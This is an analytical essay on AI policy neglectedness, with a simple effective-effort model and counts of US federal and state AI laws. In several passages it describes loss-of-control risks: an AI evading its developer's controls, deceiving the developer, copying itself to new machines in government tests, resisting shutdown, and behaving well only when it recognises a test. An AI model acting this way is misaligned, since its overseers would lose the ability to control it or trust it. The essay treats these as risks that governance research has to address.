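# Whether Ethics, Industry and National-Security AI Policy Work Makes Catastrophic-Risk Governance Less Neglected

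## The AI policy field and the place of catastrophic risk in it

AI policy is the work of making or trying to influence the laws, standards and official decisions that govern how people build and use artificial intelligence. Its subjects have little in common beyond the technology. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who led the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, listed some of them in an essay for the university's Future of Humanity Institute: surveillance, autonomous weapons, automated decisions about jobs, loans and criminal sentences, self-driving cars, social media, tax, competition law, and controls on trade and investment.

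A much smaller body of work concerns catastrophe, meaning events in which an AI system causes or enables mass death, or damage on a scale far beyond ordinary accidents. Catastrophic-risk governance consists of the laws, institutions, standards and agreements whose purpose is to prevent or limit such events. In an 80,000 Hours interview from around 2018, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe put his group at "almost a dozen" people. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018) set out a research agenda for a field that barely existed. By 2023 the field had grown enough that Matthijs Maas needed a long literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, to map it. Maas defined the field broadly, including studies of today's systems and even histories of other technologies if they helped with part of the problem, whether or not the researchers had catastrophe in mind. If that is a fair way to count research,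 it may also be a fair way to count policy work. The size of the effort against catastrophe would then depend on which other work turns out to help prevent or limit it.

### What counts as catastrophic

California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on the largest AI developers, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The harm must also come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it evades the control of its developer or user; or it does something without meaningful human oversight that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

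The law applies to frontier models, the most capable models of their time. California counts a general-purpose model as one if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heavier duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers can tell in advance whether a model will cross the computation threshold, but the threshold becomes outdated as methods improve, so from 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to change it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, instead defines the frontier by capability and sets no numerical threshold.

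California's threshold of fifty casualties is far below the harm some researchers fear. The World Internet Conference reserves the phrase "catastrophic and existential risks" for widespread, hard-to-reverse consequences that could threaten humanity's long-term survival. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than 100 experts with advisers from over 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that some specialists take even human extinction seriously. A rule that works well at California's threshold may do very little against harms that large.

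### Misuse, loss of control and racing

Misuse means people using AI to cause harm. Some of it is already routine. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers actively use general-purpose AI in their cyber operations. Worries about catastrophic misuse are mostly about weapons. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

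Loss of control means an AI system pursuing ends its developers or users did not intend, in ways they cannot stop. According to Bengio and colleagues, this would happen only if the system could undermine oversight, had a propensity to do so, and had been deployed with the access and permissions to do damage. Experts disagree sharply about the odds. Some find extinction plausible, while others argue that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked those abilities, but they drew on evidence from before December 2025. They also reported that the length of task an agent can complete alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and at that rate conclusions about what AI cannot yet do soon become outdated.

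Racing between developers or states is harder to blame on anyone. Dafoe argues that parties who believe they are in a winner-take-all contest have a strong incentive to "cut corners" on safety, even when each would prefer that everyone slowed down. He groups racing with what he calls structural risks, and compares these to the harms that followed the combustion engine, such as strategic bombers and climate change, for which no single person or firm was to blame. A race makes misuse and loss of control more likely because hurried developers test less. It also creates other dangers, including war between powers that fear falling behind.

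California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most of the risk from competition between states, because it requires a single incident involving one company's model and exempts lawful activity of the federal government. The World Internet Conference also leaves military AI out of its study. These are two of the more careful attempts to define a catastrophe, and their omissions reflect who writes the definitions and what they have the power to regulate.

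Present harms are those already occurring at scale, such as discrimination by automated systems, fraud, deepfakes and harm to children from chatbots. Bengio and colleagues call the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images well documented, though systematic data on how common it is remain limited. The World Internet Conference judges that crime, false information and failures in critical systems are today's most pressing concerns, and that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are still poorly understood. The boundary between present harms and catastrophic risk is unclear, mainly because of cyberattacks. A technique used to attack one hospital, which is a present harm, might meet California's threshold for catastrophic risk if used against a power grid.

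### Measures aimed at catastrophe

A measure is catastrophe-specific if it exists to prevent or limit catastrophic events. A rough test is whether anyone would still fund it if nobody feared catastrophe.

Safety frameworks are the most common example. In them, a company describes which model abilities would be dangerous, how it will look for them and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. SB 53 made the practice mandatory for large developers in California, who must publish a framework, follow it, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days.

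Frameworks depend on dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model can do what a catastrophe would require. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o on tasks that an AI system would need to master to copy itself to new machines and keep running. Both did well at obtaining computing power, but their results on the other tasks were uneven. Developers have since replaced both models, but the method also applies to newer ones.

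Incident reports cover problems that the tests miss. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reportable events are narrow. One that a consumer-protection office would have little reason to ask about is a model deceiving its own developer, outside a test, to get around the developer's controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk.

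The last example is the authority to halt a model. The World Internet Conference recommends that developers and governments set capability thresholds before release and keep the ability to take over, scale back, roll back or shut down a system whose failure could be widespread and irreversible. SB 53 gives no state office such a power. California Assembly analysts called the bill "a very light-touch approach" built on transparency, much narrower than the frontier-model bill the governor had vetoed the year before.

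Few countries have gone beyond policy documents on AI risk. The World Internet Conference examined public information on 24 countries up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. An equally low share had the capacity to limit what deployed systems may do. These indicators cover all frontier AI risks, so the shares for catastrophic risk alone are probably lower.

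### The four groups in the wider field

Fairness and consumer advocates want to stop AI from harming people now through biased decisions on jobs or credit, surveillance, and chatbots that endanger children. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, call them "the ethicists" for want of a better word, and describe their long feud with the "doomers" who worry about catastrophe. The advocates publish research reports, testify, and submit written comments on draft rules. When Colorado held a hearing on its AI rules on 26 October 2026, EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, filed comments with two other organisations and sent a lawyer to testify.

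The Colorado rules are also a fair sample of what this side has achieved. In 2024 the state passed the country's first comprehensive AI law, after state senator Robert Rodriguez campaigned against discrimination by AI, but the law never took effect. Rodriguez called it "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the replacement covers only automated systems that make consequential decisions about people and drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The replacement is still binding law. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) notes that it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's own rules on automated decisions. Some advocates think a weak law can be worse than it looks. The AI Now Institute's *The storm clouds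 looming past the state moratorium* warns against a federal statute that would require basic disclosures and then bar states from going further.

Company policy teams and the trade associations that lobby for many firms at once want rules that are cheap to follow and consistent from place to place, with plenty of time to prepare. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce in connection with the same October hearing, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado for narrower wording and for a delay of at least twelve months after the final rules, or failing that a grace period or staged deadlines. Lobbying can also be blunter. *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, an opinion piece in Transformer, a newsletter on AI politics, recounts that while the EU's AI Act was being drafted, Google reportedly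 proposed pasting a phrase from its own ethics guidelines into EU recommendations, and that Meta sent policymakers a 134-page document of proposed changes.

Yet companies also produced the safety frameworks, the most widespread measure specific to catastrophic risk, before any law required them to. California's legislators acknowledged this in SB 53's findings and said they were making the practice compulsory because reporting was uneven across developers.

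Trade and national-security officials want to keep rivals from gaining a military or economic lead through AI, and to protect any lead their own country has. They control exports, screen foreign investment and guard secrets. Their best-known policy is the restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, which the US Commerce Department issued in October 2022 and has revised several times since. The official justification for these controls is military advantage, and catastrophic risk plays little part in it. Still, the national-security and catastrophic-risk communities overlap in Washington, and Arnold and Toner observe that many people concerned with catastrophic risk are closer to national-security hawks than to ethicists.

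Government testing institutes try to find out what new models can do and inform officials early. They run tests, fund outside research and write shared scientific assessments. The UK AI Security Institute provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, and Singapore AISI published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has a separate section on assessing loss-of-control risk. Of the four groups, these institutes do the work closest to catastrophic risk. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capability.

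### Why neglect matters

People choosing where to work or donate care about neglect because returns diminish. The first few people on a problem take the best opportunities, such as drafting the first reporting rule or briefing the one legislator who has asked about it, and leave less valuable work for those who arrive later. A common simplification is that the total good done grows with the logarithm of effort, so the value of one more worker is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number already there. On that assumption, an extra person in a field of ten does a hundred times as much good as one in a field of a thousand, if the two problems are equally large and tractable. This rule of thumb probably fails at the very start, when a field may need a handful of people before any of them gets much done. Dafoe guessed that around 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from things other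 than its findings, such as trained people, contacts and credibility with decision-makers. These assets build on one another, which can push returns up for a while before they fall.

It is hard to decide whom to count as working on catastrophic risk. Dafoe called AI governance "relatively neglected" when the field was small enough for him to know most of it. Counting only people whose stated purpose is preventing catastrophe still gives a small number today. The number grows quickly if it includes testers and the officials and company staff whose work bears on the same dangers. But a large count can make the problem look less neglected than it is, because most countries may still have no working way to report an incident or restrict a deployed model.

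Work by advocates, companies, security officials and testing institutes could leave less for people focused on catastrophic risk to do, make their work more valuable, or take away the attention, money and legislative time they need.

There is no reason to expect the same answer for all four groups. A rule on hiring software does nothing directly about pathogens, while a testing institute measures some of the AI abilities that worry weapons experts. Companies write frameworks for preventing catastrophe while their trade associations press for looser rules elsewhere. Chip controls may slow a rival but also convince it that it is in a race. The answer may also differ by risk. Police and security services already work to stop people from hurting others, so they need no persuading to address misuse. Loss of control has no such established profession working on it, and the officials who largely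 control a race between states are also partly responsible for winning it.

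## Substitute, complement, displacement: three ways other work can affect neglect

The usual argument for working on catastrophic-risk governance because so few people do it runs as follows:

1. Most AI policy work does not aim at preventing catastrophe.
2. Work that does not aim at preventing catastrophe does little to prevent it.
3. So little effective effort goes to preventing catastrophe.
4. So an added unit of work there (a person-year, say, or a grant) is worth more than the same unit elsewhere.

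A small share of a large field can still be a lot of people, so showing that the effort is small takes a headcount as well as a proportion. In *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours estimates that about 300 people were working on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2022, cites a 2025 analysis that counted 1,100, and guesses that there are now a few thousand. For comparison, the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees. The AI counts include technical researchers as well as policy staff, so the number working on governance is smaller.

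Neglect makes extra work valuable only if the problem is large, people can make progress on it, and others have stayed away for bad reasons. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* states the last condition explicitly and singles out one bad reason as especially important, which is that other people may not value what the work would protect, such as the interests of future generations. Good opportunities probably remain if officials ignore loss of control because it sounds like science fiction, but may not if they ignore it because nobody can tell them which rule would help.

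### Where each relation enters the argument

Other work is a substitute if it delivers part of the protection that catastrophe-focused work would deliver. Substitution undermines the claim that untargeted work does little. 80,000 Hours distinguishes "direct effort" by people consciously working on a problem from "indirect effort" by people working on something nearby, and gives ageing as an example. Few scientists try to prevent ageing itself, but biomedical research is enormous, and most of the progress against ageing probably comes from it. If AI policy resembles medicine in this respect, counting only self-described catastrophe specialists would greatly underestimate the relevant effort.

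Displacement occurs when other work draws attention, staff, money or legislative time away from catastrophic-risk governance. This does not undermine the claim about untargeted work, and it strengthens the case for joining the catastrophe-focused group because it makes the shortage of effort worse.

Complementarity leads to the same conclusion for a different reason. Other work is a complement if it raises the value of each added unit of catastrophe-focused work, and it can do that whether the existing effort is small or large. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of research on how organisations fit together, gives the general definition that doing more of one thing "increases the returns from doing more of the other". If the wider field helps catastrophe specialists in this way, the world needs more of them, although people sometimes infer from that help that it needs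 fewer.

The definition concerns the return on the next unit, not the average return. Equitable Growth's *Has David Autor Gotten Himself Hopelessly Confused* makes this point in criticizing the economist David Autor, who had said that machinery complements construction workers because a worker with a front-end loader gets more done than one with a shovel. That comparison describes the average worker's output, which doesn't establish whether the machine makes one more worker worth hiring. In AI policy, a government testing institute might make every existing specialist more productive and still leave little for an additional one to do.

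Two kinds of work can be both substitutes and complements. Dafoe's essay for the Future of Humanity Institute discusses technical safety research and efforts to manage competition between AI developers. Progress on either reduces the burden on the other, so they are partial substitutes. But safety researchers might also invent ways to verify what an AI system is doing. Governments could use these to check compliance with an agreement, which would make work on the agreement more valuable.

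### Adding up effective effort

A simple model shows how large these effects could be. Let D be the number of people working directly on catastrophic risk, let W be the number in some other group, such as fairness advocates, and let s be the share of that group's work that also protects against catastrophe. Effective effort, E, is then

E = D + s₁W₁ + s₂W₂ + …

with one term for each group. Under the logarithmic rule of thumb, the value of one more direct worker is proportional to 1/E. Substitution means that s is above zero, so a larger W raises E and lowers the value of an added person. Displacement means that D falls as W rises. Complementarity does not appear in the sum at all. It needs a separate multiplier, m, which rises with W and makes the value of an added person m/E.

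Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* gives a reason for using the logarithm. It describes a field with many separate problems, whose difficulty varies by several orders of magnitude and has no strong link to how much good a solution would do. If people take the easy problems first, each doubling of total effort produces about the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt thinks that lobbying for a range of related policy changes, among other fields, might fit this description. The result fails where one achievement is worth far more than the rest. Catastrophe policy may be such a case, because an effective agreement between the United States and China might be worth more than every state law combined.

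Suppose, using invented numbers, that 300 people work directly on catastrophic-risk governance. Another 2,000 work on AI ethics and consumer protection, and 3% of what they do also guards against catastrophe (s = 0.03). A further 1,000 work on AI in national security, with s = 0.2. The ethics staff contribute the equivalent of 60 people and the security staff 200, so effective effort is 560. An added person is worth 300/560 of what they would be worth if the other groups did not exist, a fall of 46%. The fall always equals the share of effective effort that comes from outside the direct group, here 260 out of 560.

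Suppose next that the 3,000 others draw 150 people out of direct work, perhaps by offering better-paid or more secure jobs. If we ignore anything those 150 contribute from their new jobs, effective effort is 410 and the value of an added person falls by only 27%.

| Illustrative case | Direct workers | Spillover from others | Effective effort | Value of an added person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wider field | 300 | 0 | 300 | 100 |
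| Wider field, nobody displaced | 300 | 260 | 560 | 54 |
| Wider field, 150 displaced | 150 | 260 | 410 | 73 |
| Wider field, 260 displaced | 40 | 260 | 300 | 100 |

The last row is the break-even point. If the wider field reduces the direct group by more than 260 people, or about 0.087 for each of the 3,000 others, it does net harm on catastrophic risk, though rules against bias are worth having for other reasons. The 0.087 is an average over the two groups, and the break-even for each group equals its own s. Security staff break even when they reduce the direct group by one person for every five of them, and ethics staff when they reduce it by one for every 33.

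The final column helps a funder decide where one more salary would do the most good, but effective effort shows whether the wider field has helped. An added person is worth more with 150 people displaced than with none because the world is worse protected.

Complementarity could offset the fall entirely. To bring the value of an added person back to its starting level, the wider field would have to multiply the return on direct work by 1.87 (560/300) if nobody were displaced, or by 1.37 if 150 people were. Multipliers of that size are not absurd, because a rule that developers must report dangerous incidents accomplishes little if no official can understand the reports. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* lists governments' ability to monitor and understand AI capabilities as an area where AI safety genuinely overlaps with other political priorities,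 and warns advocates against inventing such overlaps.

The answers are no more reliable than the guesses about s. If the security staff's share were 0.05 instead of 0.2, total spillover would be 110 and, with nobody displaced, the fall would be 27%. The fall also depends on the size of the direct group, and would be 19% with 1,100 direct workers and the original spillover of 260.

The nearest precedent for estimating s is a 2020 forum post on technical research, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. It estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI, and multiplied that by a rough fraction whose work might help control very advanced systems. It then treated each unit of this adjacent work as 80% less effective than work aimed at the problem. Even so, the academic contribution came out at the same order of magnitude as the dedicated field's,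 with very wide uncertainty. One commenter thought the discount far too small and credited the dedicated field with something like 70% of the valuable work, arguing that the core problems need people who are actually trying to solve them. In the model above, a 70% share means a fall of 30%. Another commenter suggested that adjacent fields branch out as they grow, so a shrinking share of the new work is close to the problem. If that holds for policy, a fixed s will overstate what a growing field contributes.

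A better objection to the whole exercise, from the same discussion, is that nearly every cause has adjacent work. A commenter wrote that it would be weird to say animal welfare is not neglected because universities study animals. Neglect is judged by comparing an added unit of catastrophe-focused work with a unit elsewhere. Spillover changes that comparison only if it is unusually large for AI, and probably not by much when the alternatives are very different causes. 80,000 Hours scores crowdedness so that two points mark a tenfold difference, and going from 300 people to 560 moves the score by about half a point. In its own comparison, spending on global health and on factory farming differs by a factor of more than 1,000, or over six points. For a funder choosing between two AI policy projects, though, a fall of 46% could easily decide the choice.

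### One total for several risks

Using a single total treats catastrophic risk as one problem. Suppose the 300 direct workers are split evenly between misuse and loss of control, and all 260 units of spillover go to misuse. Effective effort on misuse rises from 150 to 410, so an added person there is worth 63% less. Effective effort on loss of control stays at 150, so that risk is as neglected as before.

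Displacement makes the total even more misleading. Suppose the wider field draws 75 people away from work on each risk. Misuse now has 335 units of effort and loss of control has 75. The total is 410, up from the original 300, even though loss of control has lost half its workforce. Under the logarithm, every doubling of effort on a risk is worth the same, so the wider field has added about 1.16 doublings on misuse and removed one on loss of control. If a doubling matters even 20% more for loss of control than for misuse, the result is a net loss.

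Splitting the problem too finely can make almost any risk look neglected. 80,000 Hours points out that narrow problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones, as malaria does next to global health, and that someone with a motive could choose definitions to suit their case. A reasonable test for counting work on two risks separately is whether measures against one also work against the other. Screening orders for dangerous DNA does not stop a model from deceiving its developer, so work on those risks can be counted separately. But securing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, guards against both theft and a model trying to copy itself out. Counting that work only toward misuse would exaggerate how neglected loss of control is. Comparing the harm from every kind of AI catastrophe with the number of people working on just one kind would also exaggerate neglect.

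### Hard cases

Suppose a law requires companies to hire outside auditors to check their recruitment software for bias, and this creates a profession of AI auditors. A bias audit compares how a system treats different groups of people. It does not test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, so at first s is close to zero. It may not be exactly zero, because the 2020 forum post includes parts of algorithmic fairness among the research areas relevant to controlling advanced AI.

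The larger effect would come if a legislature later wanted independent audits of frontier models. Audit firms would already have contracts, insurance and conflict-of-interest rules, and there would be some legal precedent about access to a company's systems. The bias law would then be a complement, because it would make a frontier audit rule easier to carry out, but it would protect nobody from catastrophe until someone wrote that rule. Meanwhile, the new firms might hire some of the few people able to test models for dangerous abilities, which would be displacement. One law can therefore have all three effects, in different years and on different margins.

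A security agency that tests models only for misuse in cyberattacks clearly substitutes for catastrophe specialists' work on that one risk, perhaps so well that they should work on something else. Its results also bear on loss of control, because a model would need some of the same skills to break out of its developer's systems, but they don't show whether the model has any tendency to do so. The agency might also cause displacement without taking anyone's job or budget. If legislators conclude that the government already tests AI, they may never consider a proposal to test for deception or resistance to shutdown.

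A company that backs a weak law to avoid a strong one is harder to classify, because the answer depends on how much protection the strong law would have provided and how likely it was to pass. Suppose the weak law provides 30 units of protection and the strong one would have provided 100. If the strong law had a 20% chance of passing, its expected protection was 20 units, so the weak law is a gain. If the chance was 50%, the expected protection was 50 units, so the weak law is a loss. The company's motive matters only as evidence of those odds, since companies rarely spend money to stop a bill they expect to fail. The loss is larger if the weak law is federal and preempts (overrides) state law on the same matter, because states then cannot pass a stronger law themselves.

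The last case is an official who joins a ministry to work on bias in welfare decisions and six years later drafts its rules for frontier models. The model describes a single moment, so it cannot represent someone who moves from W to D. Dafoe's essay gives a reason to think such people matter a great deal. Dafoe expects any detailed plan for international control of AI written many years ahead to fail, so the useful preparation is to have competent people whom decision-makers trust when the time comes. The essay's nuclear precedent is the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, the most serious plan for international control of the bomb. Dafoe thinks nobody would have produced it without people as technically brilliant as Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer.

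Movement between groups could easily outweigh ordinary spillover. If 1% of the 2,000 ethics staff in the example moved into direct work each year, and their employers refilled the posts, direct work would gain 60 people in three years, as many as the whole spillover assumed for that group. But people also move the other way, so the effect depends on the net flow. For example, an office may hire a specialist in catastrophic risk and then assign that person to write procurement guidelines.

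### Few people, or few working measures

Neglect can mean that few people and little money go to a problem (input neglect) or that working measures exist for few of the risks, however many people work on them (a coverage gap). The headcounts from 80,000 Hours concern inputs, while the World Internet Conference's finding that few countries have stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents concerns coverage.

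A problem can receive a lot of effort while important parts of it stay neglected. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* gives the example of nuclear war. Hundreds of millions of dollars a year go to preventing nuclear war and nuclear winter, but only a small fraction of that goes to work on how people would eat if a war blocked out the sun, such as research on foods that need no sunlight. In AI policy, ten teams might refine tests for biological misuse while nobody works out who has the authority to shut down a model that is copying itself. Under the spillover model, all ten teams would count as effective effort against catastrophe.

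A commenter on that post fairly objected that when a solution is neglected in a crowded field, there is more reason to suspect that people have considered and rejected it. Some measures against loss of control may be missing for that reason. For instance, nobody has shown that any test can rule out the possibility that a model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Hiring more agency staff does not provide a method that researchers have not yet found.

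Coverage also may not rise steadily with effort. *Against neglectedness* argues that diminishing returns should not be taken for granted, and a reporting system for AI incidents is a good example. It needs a legal duty to report, an office to receive the reports, staff who can interpret them and someone with the power to act. Three of the four may give almost no protection, so the person who supplies the missing part adds far more protection than the people who came before, which is the reverse of the order the 1/E rule gives. In such a case the wider field could help most by building the parts that catastrophe specialists are worst at, such as the office and its staff, which would make work on the legal duty more valuable.

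A problem can receive a lot of attention and remain unsolved. *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?*, a forum post on AI safety, asks for a public benchmark of when the field stops being neglected, and treats that as probably distinct from solving the problem. In a 2023 reply, Jackson Wagner suggested that a non-neglected field would look at least like the global campaigns against climate change or the American military-industrial complex. Climate policy has had ministries, treaties and large budgets for decades, but atmospheric carbon dioxide is still rising. An AI policy field with ten thousand people but no tested way to stop a dangerous model would be in much the same position. A problem can also get little attention because it has been solved, as with natural smallpox, where almost nobody now works on preventing outbreaks.

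## How much AI policy attention goes to catastrophic risk

In 2025 California and New York enacted laws aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models. These were 1.4% of the 144 AI laws that states enacted that year, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy*, a review by the legislation tracker MultiState. Of the 144, 27 contain no mandates, 22 apply only to public bodies, and 67 deal with deepfakes. The two frontier laws are 7% of the remaining 28, which place specific mandates on private developers or deployers. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) filtered more strictly in *The State of State AI*, a report for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. They found 20 bills that had passed and would bind industry directly, which makes the share 10%.

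All three percentages are correct, but they depend on other choices besides the denominator. Counting documents that mention catastrophic risk makes attention look larger than counting documents that set out a measure to address it, because a mention takes only a sentence. Bills are easy to introduce and most fail, so a count of bills shows what individual legislators care about, while a count of laws shows what a majority could agree on. A count may also treat a voluntary code and a binding statute as one instrument each.

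### Federal documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, September 2026) is probably the most detailed count of official attention in the United States. It covers 684 federal documents from AGORA, the archive of AI laws and policies that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains. AGORA holds most federal AI laws and regulations proposed or enacted since 2020, most executive orders, and some other agency documents. The last major activity on each document fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

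A language model scored every document on 24 kinds of risk. A score of 1 means no mention. A score of 2 means a mention of a few sentences at most, with no specific measures. A score of 3, "good coverage", means that the document describes measures and clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more. Hung and colleagues then computed two ratios for each risk:

- Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that mention the risk.
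- Depth is the share of those mentions that reach good coverage.

Of federal AI documents, 5.6% address the risk of AI systems pursuing their own goals, and 26% of those treat it in any detail. That amounts to about 1.5% of all federal AI documents.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22% |
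| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 16% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23.4% | 62 | 39% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 33% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 43% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 | 43% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 84 | 12.3% | 32 | 38% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26% |
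| Risks from many AI agents interacting | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11% |

More documents mention each of the two misuse categories, dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks or weapons, than mention unfair discrimination, and slightly more cover them well. Because one document can appear in several categories, the counts can't simply be added. Between 123 and 235 documents mention at least one misuse category, and between 87 and 171 mention at least one of the two fairness categories. These ranges overlap, so fairness could be level with misuse or even ahead. Still, there is little sign in these numbers that attention to bias has led governments to overlook weapons.

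The misuse rows also include harms that are not catastrophic. For example, the category for cyberattacks and weapons covers ordinary malware and autonomous weapons as well as mass-casualty plots. The paper's appendix also swaps the definitions of this category and the fraud category, probably because of a typing error. If the counts were swapped too, the figure for cyberattacks and weapons would be 160 instead of 112, and the comparison with discrimination would come out the same way.

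Loss of control gets much less attention. Discrimination gets 2.3 times as many mentions as AI pursuing its own goals and 3.7 times as many documents with good coverage. Only 38 documents mention AI pursuing its own goals, the same number that mention AI's environmental harm, and only ten in six years describe measures against it in detail. Some documents on loss of control may appear only under dangerous capabilities, since that category covers mass harm from misaligned systems as well as from malicious people. Even if every document in both categories concerned loss of control, the total would be at most 161, or 24%. The true figure is probably much closer to 38, because the dangerous-capabilities category also covers weapons development and offensive hacking, which officials had reasons to write about long before anyone worried about misaligned models.

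A count as low as 38 is also sensitive to scoring errors. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the scorer after comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. Six documents drawn at random from this collection would probably include none that mention AI pursuing its own goals, so the comparison is a weak test of how well the model detects that risk. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which hosts the results, warns that the model tends to find coverage where a document merely contains governance language. If the model wrongly counted only 2% of the 684 documents as mentioning this risk, those 14 would be more than a third of the 38. Because it probably errs toward finding coverage, 5.6% is more likely to be too high than too low.

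The same bias may explain the odd figure for racing. More than a third of the documents mention it, but only 16% of those mentions have any depth. To count as racing, competition must raise the chance that developers release unsafe systems. Many federal documents discuss competition with China, but most of them are about winning. A scorer that is generous with governance language could easily have counted some of these as mentions of racing.

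AGORA also skews the comparison by leaving out general laws that apply to AI. Civil-rights statutes and bank supervision already cover a lending model that discriminates, and criminal law already forbids making a biological weapon, whether or not a chatbot helped. Apart from liability after someone has been hurt, little existing law covers a model that evades its developer's control. AI-specific documents therefore provide a small part of the protection against discrimination and misuse but nearly all of the protection against loss of control, so the real gap is wider than the one in the table. Hung and colleagues caution that thin coverage in these documents does not prove that a risk is badly governed.

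However, the table also omits classified national-security documents, which are more likely to concern weapons and cyberattacks than hiring software. It therefore probably understates attention to catastrophic risk. National security is already the sector that the documents mention most, in 415 of the 684.

The count also isn't weighted by importance or legal force. It includes both proposals and enacted law, and a major executive order counts the same as a section of a flood-forecasting bill that lists AI among the possible subjects of research fellowships. Marginal items like that section lower every percentage but have little effect on the ratio between two risks.

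The time window matters more for loss of control, because a six-year average includes 2020 and 2021, when few officials had heard of the problem. The average will understate current attention if interest has risen since. The shares measure what officials wrote, so they can't establish whether fairness work displaced anything. That would require knowing what the same officials would have written if nobody had campaigned about bias.

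### State bills and laws

State legislatures have been much more active than Congress in making AI law. Gluck and colleagues tracked 210 bills introduced in 42 states in 2025 that could affect private companies. Bills on frontier or foundation models (large models on which other products are built) made up 2.9% of the total, and those labelled "AI safety" made up 5.4%. Larger shares covered government use of AI (14.6%), automated and high-risk decisions (11.7%), generative AI (10.9%), employment (9.6%) and health (8.8%).

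These percentages cannot be shares of 210 bills, because the smallest category is 0.4% and a single bill out of 210 would be 0.5%. They fit a total of about 239, presumably because some bills carry two labels. That would mean there were about seven frontier bills and thirteen safety bills. "AI safety" is a loose label that doesn't necessarily refer to catastrophic risk, so seven is the firmer number. MultiState counted 1,208 state AI bills that year, since it included bills on crime, elections and schools that Gluck and colleagues left out. Seven would be 0.6% of that total.

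Once introduced, frontier bills passed more often than most. Two of roughly seven, the California and New York bills, became law, while only about 9% of the 210 bills had passed when Gluck and colleagues published in October. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be luck, but it at least suggests that catastrophic-risk bills are rare because few legislators write them, not because legislatures are unusually hostile to them.

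The 2026 figures are less encouraging. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports a count by New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which found that the states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July, plus 28 on data centres. Fourteen of the 109 regulate companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, out of more than 100 bills on the subject. At least six restrict how health insurers use AI. On frontier models, Connecticut had enacted only whistleblower protection for developers' employees, and Illinois legislators had passed a bill requiring yearly outside audits that was not yet law. Frontier models were therefore the subject of one narrow provision in 109 laws, or two in 110 counting the Illinois bill.

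Attention shifted to children, consumers and electricity bills, not to fairness. Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination in the same six months, with Colorado's retreat as the main example. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump threatened to challenge state AI laws in court but said that federal preemption should spare laws on child safety and data centres. Babwah Brennen thinks this may have nudged legislators toward those two subjects, but that both would probably have been popular anyway.

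A count that stops on 1 July can be badly misleading, however. By that date in 2025, the states had enacted 121 AI laws, none of them a frontier safety law. California and New York both enacted frontier safety laws in the second half of the year, when the total rose to 159. California usually passes its technology laws late, and in July it was still considering several AI bills, as were Massachusetts and New Jersey. Totals also differ between trackers. NYU counted 159 laws for 2025 and MultiState counted 144, presumably because they define "AI law" differently.

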